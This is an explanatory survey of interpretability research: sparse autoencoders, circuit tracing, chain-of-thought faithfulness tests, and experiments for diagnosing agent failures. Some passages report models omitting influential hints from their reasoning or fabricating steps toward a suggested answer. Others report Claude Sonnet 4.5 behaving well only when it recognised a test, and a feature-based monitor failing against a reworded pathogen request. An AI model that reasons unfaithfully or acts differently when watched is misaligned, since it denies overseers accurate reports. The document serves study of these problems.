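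Autoencoder features also gave disappointing results on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues repeated their harmful-request test using these features instead of the model's full activity. A classifier based on a single feature did badly even on its training examples. One based on about 20 features learned those examples but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, so the reconstruction had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

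The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, a difference that a classifier could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. After these and similar results, the Google DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them for exploring problems whose cause is unknown.

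### Changing the activity to test a cause

Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by changing the feature while the model is running, because neither a probe nor an autoencoder can show this by itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated those for "California", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for "Dallas", the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for producing a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals.

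These changes are strong evidence that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combines the two-step route with a shortcut.

Such experiments can mislead in two ways. First, researchers may have to push a feature far beyond its usual range to get an effect, and the model may then behave differently from normal. In a test that switched the model from giving opposites to giving synonyms, they had to make the synonym features six times as strong as normal. Second, when researchers switch off one part of a model, another part may take over its work. The output then stays the same, and the switched-off part looks unimportant even though the model normally uses it.

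### Circuit tracing

Researchers can test a cause only once they have an idea of what it might be. Circuit tracing helps them form one by mapping how features influence each other on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts what the neurons would output. It had 30 million features across all layers.
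2. They ran the replacement on a prompt and added a correction wherever it differed from the real model. They kept the attention weights of the real model unchanged.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew these contributions as a graph without the minor ones.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand, for instance several that respond to Texas.
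5. They tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the real model.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The corrections in the second step show how much the replacement misses, but nobody can interpret them. Because the attention weights are fixed, the method also can't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another. In the test with opposites, part of the mechanism worked by changing where the model attended, so that part did not appear in the graph.

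Replacement networks may also be unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and checked whether the 20 most active features stayed the same in five open models with up to about 2 billion weights. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in GPT-2's autoencoders averaged 0.37 on the Jaccard index, or about 11 shared features out of 20. After a full paraphrase, it averaged 0.13, or about 5 out of 20. Gemma 2's autoencoders had higher overlaps of 0.78 and 0.54. In one example, rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen changed the active features from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on them would have let a dangerous request through.

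The explanation may have changed because the model's behavior did. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word replacements, and some dictionary synonyms alter the meaning. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared one of GPT-2's autoencoders directly with the model and calculated a guaranteed limit on the difference between them for a whole range of rewordings. Special training reduced this limit by about 90%. But the limit applies to one layer at a time, and even after the training, only two or three of the 20 main features were guaranteed to remain active.

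### Asking the model

It would be much easier to ask a model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Circuit tracing revealed a different method with two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a result ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The tracing showed no sign of the carrying that the model described.

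This need not be a deliberate falsehood. The model learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, so nothing ensured that the two would match. The explanation describes a valid way to add, but it is not faithful because it doesn't state what caused the model's output. It also doesn't show how widely the model uses the same mechanism. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also helped the model complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998.

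### Does written reasoning mention what mattered?

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain of thought can influence the answer and still leave out other causes.

Researchers can test for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

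Young then tested 12 newer and older open models on 498 questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

| What the hint says about the wrong option | Answers it changed | Share with the hint acknowledged |
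|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag marks it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The higher figures are weak evidence that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model all contributed. The scores also depend on how answers are marked. The figures above come from a single model acting as judge. A second method, which combined keywords with a vote by three other models, raised the overall share from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the share for Qwen3.5 27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young also ran each question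 only once without a hint, so some models may have switched to the hinted option by chance and had nothing to acknowledge.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have no room to mention the hint.

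*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have committed to an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, as is probably the case with long multiplication. But a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps are valid, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out in a study of school mathematics. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

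Models might still have some access to their own internal states that outsiders lack. According to Barez and colleagues, models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity, even without being trained to do so. But in another experiment, models predicted their own temperature setting no better than they predicted the settings of other models, so their apparent self-knowledge may partly be general knowledge about how such models behave.

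### Is partial understanding enough?

By late 2026, researchers could answer some specific questions about a model's internals, but nobody could explain a leading model as a whole. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Computing time is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues report that training the replacement features for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours, and leading models are far larger.

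*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the Google DeepMind team's change of course at the end of 2025, calls near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach but argues that partial understanding is already useful. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the effect, so the true rate is uncertain, but the original zero was clearly misleading. The researchers found this out using one direction, without a map of the whole model. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works,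 and that developers need several different methods to judge whether a system is safe.

Others still aim for full understanding, partly by building models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with mostly zero weights, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular simple task. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of that project, compares the result with a well-known 2022 study. The earlier study explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the neurons. The new models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity.

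That is progress, but the new models are simpler partly because the researchers trained them to be. The team's summary, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, says that they are extremely expensive to train and run, and that nobody is likely to build leading models this way. The essay concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers can devise. Its author hopes that an interpretable version of a small, early model would reveal patterns that make larger ones easier to study.

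A more basic objection is that a complete explanation might be too large for anyone to understand. Lindsey and colleagues describe massive complexity even behind answers to simple prompts. Reading one label per second for all 30 million features in their replacement network would take nearly a year without a break, and the labels don't include the connections between features. A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that models absorb much of the world's detail, more than any person can hold in mind. Asking only one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of the answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it.

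Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without following every molecule because they know which details they can safely ignore. For language models, Barez and colleagues note, it remains unclear how much a simplified explanation leaves out and how much the omissions matter. Even very small networks have been hard to explain fully. Researchers published an explanation in 2023 of how such networks learn a type of algebra, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety report state which part of a model was examined. Evidence can support the claim "We found no mechanism for deception in the connections we checked", but present methods cannot establish that the model has no such mechanism.

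## Why opacity makes the other limits hard to diagnose

When a language model gives a wrong answer, the wording of the prompt, a bad plan or a forgotten fact may be to blame, and the answer can look the same in each case. If developers could read the cause from the model's internal activity, they would know what to repair. They mostly can't, so opacity makes the other three limitations harder to deal with. The argument has three premises:

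1. One wrong answer can have several possible causes.
2. Different causes call for different remedies.
3. The model's behaviour alone often fits more than one cause.

There is little dispute about the first two premises. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested agents with ten memory systems and found that the same wrong answer could need different repairs. *ProbeAgent* (2026) makes the same point about agents that edit code or navigate websites. The third premise is easier to challenge, because researchers can do more than look at one answer.

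### An agent that repeats finished work

Suppose an agent has to move 40 customer records to a new database. After moving 25, it starts again at the first. This has at least four possible explanations.

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad planning | The agent never worked out which step should come next | A fixed checklist or a model that plans better |
| Lost record | A summary left out the note that 25 records were finished | Better summaries, or a progress file |
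| Misread record | The note was in the context, but the model took "25 done" to mean only record number 25 | Clearer notes |
| Reaction to wording | The instructions said "be thorough", and the model treated this as a request to redo the work | Different instructions |

A log of the model's inputs can show whether the model failed because a note never reached it. The log is less useful if the note was there. *PIVOT* (2026), which traces an agent's wrong answers back through its earlier steps, reports that the most common failure was ignoring available information rather than lacking it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies failures, acknowledges that missing information can look like poor reasoning. The original mistake may also date from an earlier session, according to *MemTrace* (2026).

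A common way to find the cause of a failure is to have a person or another model read the transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader cannot distinguish a cause from something that accompanies the failure. It cites a study of 150 transcripts in which agents often failed to verify their work even in successful runs. If the agent with the customer records also skipped a check, a reader might blame the skipped check even though it made no difference.

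### Longer runs in the T1 project

Yang, Shi and colleagues (September 2026) ran into almost exactly this problem in *T1*, where they used reinforcement learning to train a 122-billion-weight model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. When an agent's context filled up, the program requested a summary. In one series of training runs, the requested summary length didn't match the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The program then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts ran out of time.

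Training continued to produce attempts and rewards, so nothing signalled a fault. A developer who saw only the longer runs could have blamed inefficient planning and penalised their length. Yang and colleagues point out that this penalty would not have fixed the memory failure.

The number of turns also rose at other points in the project, for different reasons. In experiments with a smaller model, the reward for each passed test encouraged agents to prolong their work, and one form of length penalty made the number of turns grow uncontrollably past 50. In the main training run, the additional turns were apparently useful, as the average rose from about 10 to 21 while the share of solved tasks on a separate test rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

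The missing summaries only partly support the argument about opacity, because the fault was in the program around the model. Counting failed summaries is enough to reveal the fault, without understanding the network.

### Three causes behind one complaint

The same is true of a case in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated changes:

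- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude went on working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

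The first change affected how much the model could work out, the second what it remembered, and the third how it responded to the prompt. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees were using different versions of the program and that the tests were too narrow.

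Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, but they don't show that there were three causes. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm one of them, a bug. It found the effect of another, an instruction in the prompt, by removing lines one by one and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

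### Hazards that the model misses but a probe finds

Interpretability might identify causes that no log records, and perhaps help repair them. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each one required action. Of these cases, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of medicines. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of the hazards (45%) in its written answers.

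A probe trained on the model's internal activity did far better. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, it scored the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% from this figure and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two percentages measure different things. Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of all cases correctly, while the model's answers were right in 70%. If the probe did detect the model's knowledge, more medical training would be the wrong remedy, because the model would already contain the knowledge it needs and fail to use it.

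Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal activity as they generated answers. Besides Qwen, they used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down. The table shows the main result for each method.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
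| Turning off concepts linked to hazards | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features linked to hazards | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, at high strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering along a "truthfulness" direction, at high strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering did no better than turning off random concepts, which corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 correct detections. The last two methods are nearly the same, since both add the average difference in activity between detected and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers. At a lower strength, each lost as many detections as it gained. The autoencoder result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general, because the researchers trained theirs on only these 400 cases. Its features were also barely sparse,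 with an average of 1,455 out of 16,384 active at once.

The study gives good evidence that these repairs mostly failed, but weaker evidence that the model had encoded the answers. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A rule that labelled every physician-written case as hazardous would be right 80% of the time without any medical knowledge. The probe also did almost as well at the first layer as at its best one, so it may have relied partly on vocabulary or style.

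The model's 45% is probably too low as well, because the program that checked its answers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed similar advice in other words. A refined version raised the share of detected hazards to 73%. So the probe's result could mean either that the model fails to use knowledge it has or that the probe has found something other than that knowledge.

### Web agents that invent page elements

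In November 2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* reported a more successful repair. Qwen2.5-7B had to choose from a list of possible actions on each live web page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when looking for a Tesla on a used-car site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop".

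The researchers found when the error arises and which part of the prompt contributes to it. A probe could partly predict an invented action before the model wrote any tokens, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model was about to write "Search", adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of that word to 33%, while adding noise to the task description left it at 67%.

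The experiments did not establish which property of the list of elements misled the model or which parts of the network were responsible. Adjusting groups of attention heads and neurons repaired at most 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying the neurons in a single layer caused errors, but often of a different kind, such as meaningless strings of characters instead of plausible buttons. The relevant input also varied, because in about half of the valid steps the model had used the same element before and could copy its name from the history, even when the list was unreadable.

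Steering the model along the probe's direction turned 85% of invented actions into valid ones and 7% of valid actions into invented ones. At the original error rate, that would reduce the share of invented actions from about 33% to 9%. But when the researchers changed the list from JSON to numbered entries, the same steering corrected only 58% of invented actions. These results are uncertain because the percentages imply only about 41 invented actions in the first test and 31 in the second. Still, the drop suggests that the repair is sensitive to the prompt's format.

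A simpler remedy for this particular failure is for the program to reject any action that isn't on the list it already has and ask the model to choose again. This would catch every invented action without a probe. Neither approach ensures the new action is useful, since the researchers counted any action on the list as a repair.

### A misleading internal explanation

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a case in which an internal clue pointed to a cause that failed a direct test. The researchers gave GPT-2, a small, old model, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

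Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that "the keys" reliably caused failures, but they could not reliably explain why from the model's internal features. The autoencoder feature most closely associated with failure had a label about cryptographic keys, which suggests that the model confuses ordinary keys with encryption keys and loses track of the sentence. But when they removed the feature, the number of correct answers on those 45 sentences fell from three to two. They also repeated the analysis with five sets of random sentences. "The keys" caused failure rates of 75% to 93% in every set, but the feature ranked first in only one.

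### Diagnosis by experiment

Results like these support a reply to the third premise. Researchers can change one thing at a time and see whether the failure disappears, without examining the model's internals. The table lists four such experiments.

| Experiment | What it isolates | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the plan | If the agent now succeeds, its difficulty was in finding the plan | If it still fails, whether it made errors in execution or didn't follow the plan |
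| Shorten the context | If the agent now succeeds, the length or the removed text caused the failure | Whether the model had missed a fact, been distracted or copied its own mistakes |
| Rename the symbols | If performance drops, the model depends on familiar names | Whether it recalled solutions or the names merely made reasoning easier |
| Vary the wording | If one wording works reliably, the model has the ability | If every wording fails, whether an untested one would work |

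Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by supplying the plan for a running sum. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans separately, so if an agent plans well but completes few tasks, the fault is probably in execution. In realistic tasks, however, supplying a plan also tells the model which facts matter. An agent that succeeds only with the plan may have needed that hint rather than the order of the steps. Similarly, whoever shortens a context must decide what is relevant, which may be the hardest part of the task.

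Zhu and colleagues use such experiments to locate memory failures. They test the agent normally, then with a perfect search of its notes, and finally with the relevant passages from the original conversations. Suppose its accuracy is 50%, 60% and 85%, respectively. Search errors would then account for 10 points of the lost accuracy and poor notes for 25. The remaining 15 points would come from how the model used the information, since the last test gave it everything it needed.

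These numbers help identify what to repair first, but they don't guarantee how much each repair will gain. If a note was never written, testing with a perfect search can't show whether the ordinary search would have missed it even if it had been written. Better notes alone might therefore add less than 25 points. Zhu and colleagues present the results as a guide to repair, not as a unique breakdown of causes. The last 15 points could come from misreading, poor reasoning or sensitivity to wording.

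### Changing only the history

For agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose saving the full state partway through a task, changing only the history the model receives, and letting the agent continue. In the database example, a developer could save the state after 25 records, then run the agent several times with the original history and several times with an added line saying that records 1 to 25 are finished. If the agent continues correctly only with the added line, the failure was probably caused by a missing or unclear record of progress.

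Such experiments can reveal surprising causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite one in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. They could evidently recognise the error, so teaching them more about the subject would not have been the right remedy.

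Restoring a saved situation exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies of each state all behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the problem. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences.

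An explanation should also predict new failures. *ProbeAgent* generates tasks in which the suspected error should occur and runs the same agent on them. For example, if the phrase "be thorough" is causing the agent with the database to repeat work, the agent should also repeat work in other tasks that contain the phrase, and stop doing so when the phrase is removed.

### Prompts that nobody has tried

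Even a careful set of experiments can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. If one reasonable prompt in ten would elicit it, 20 randomly chosen prompts would still all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). It takes 29 prompts to bring this below 5%. Researchers also tend to try variations on their first idea rather than sample prompts at random. In the multiplication example at the beginning, the prompt that worked added a list of elementary skills, and rewording the question might never have led to it.

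If a probe appears to find the relevant information inside the model, that is a reason to keep looking for a better prompt. But the probe may have detected something else, as the clinical study shows. A single prompt that works reliably on many new problems is better evidence of an ability than any probe result.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that act together. Anthropic reports that its length limit, combined with other prompt changes, harmed code quality. If either of two instructions is enough to cause a fault, removing only one will not fix it.

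Internal methods have a clearer advantage when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Every behavioural experiment is a test, so the model may behave well in all of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, hidden misbehaviour appeared only after Anthropic's researchers changed the model's internal activity.
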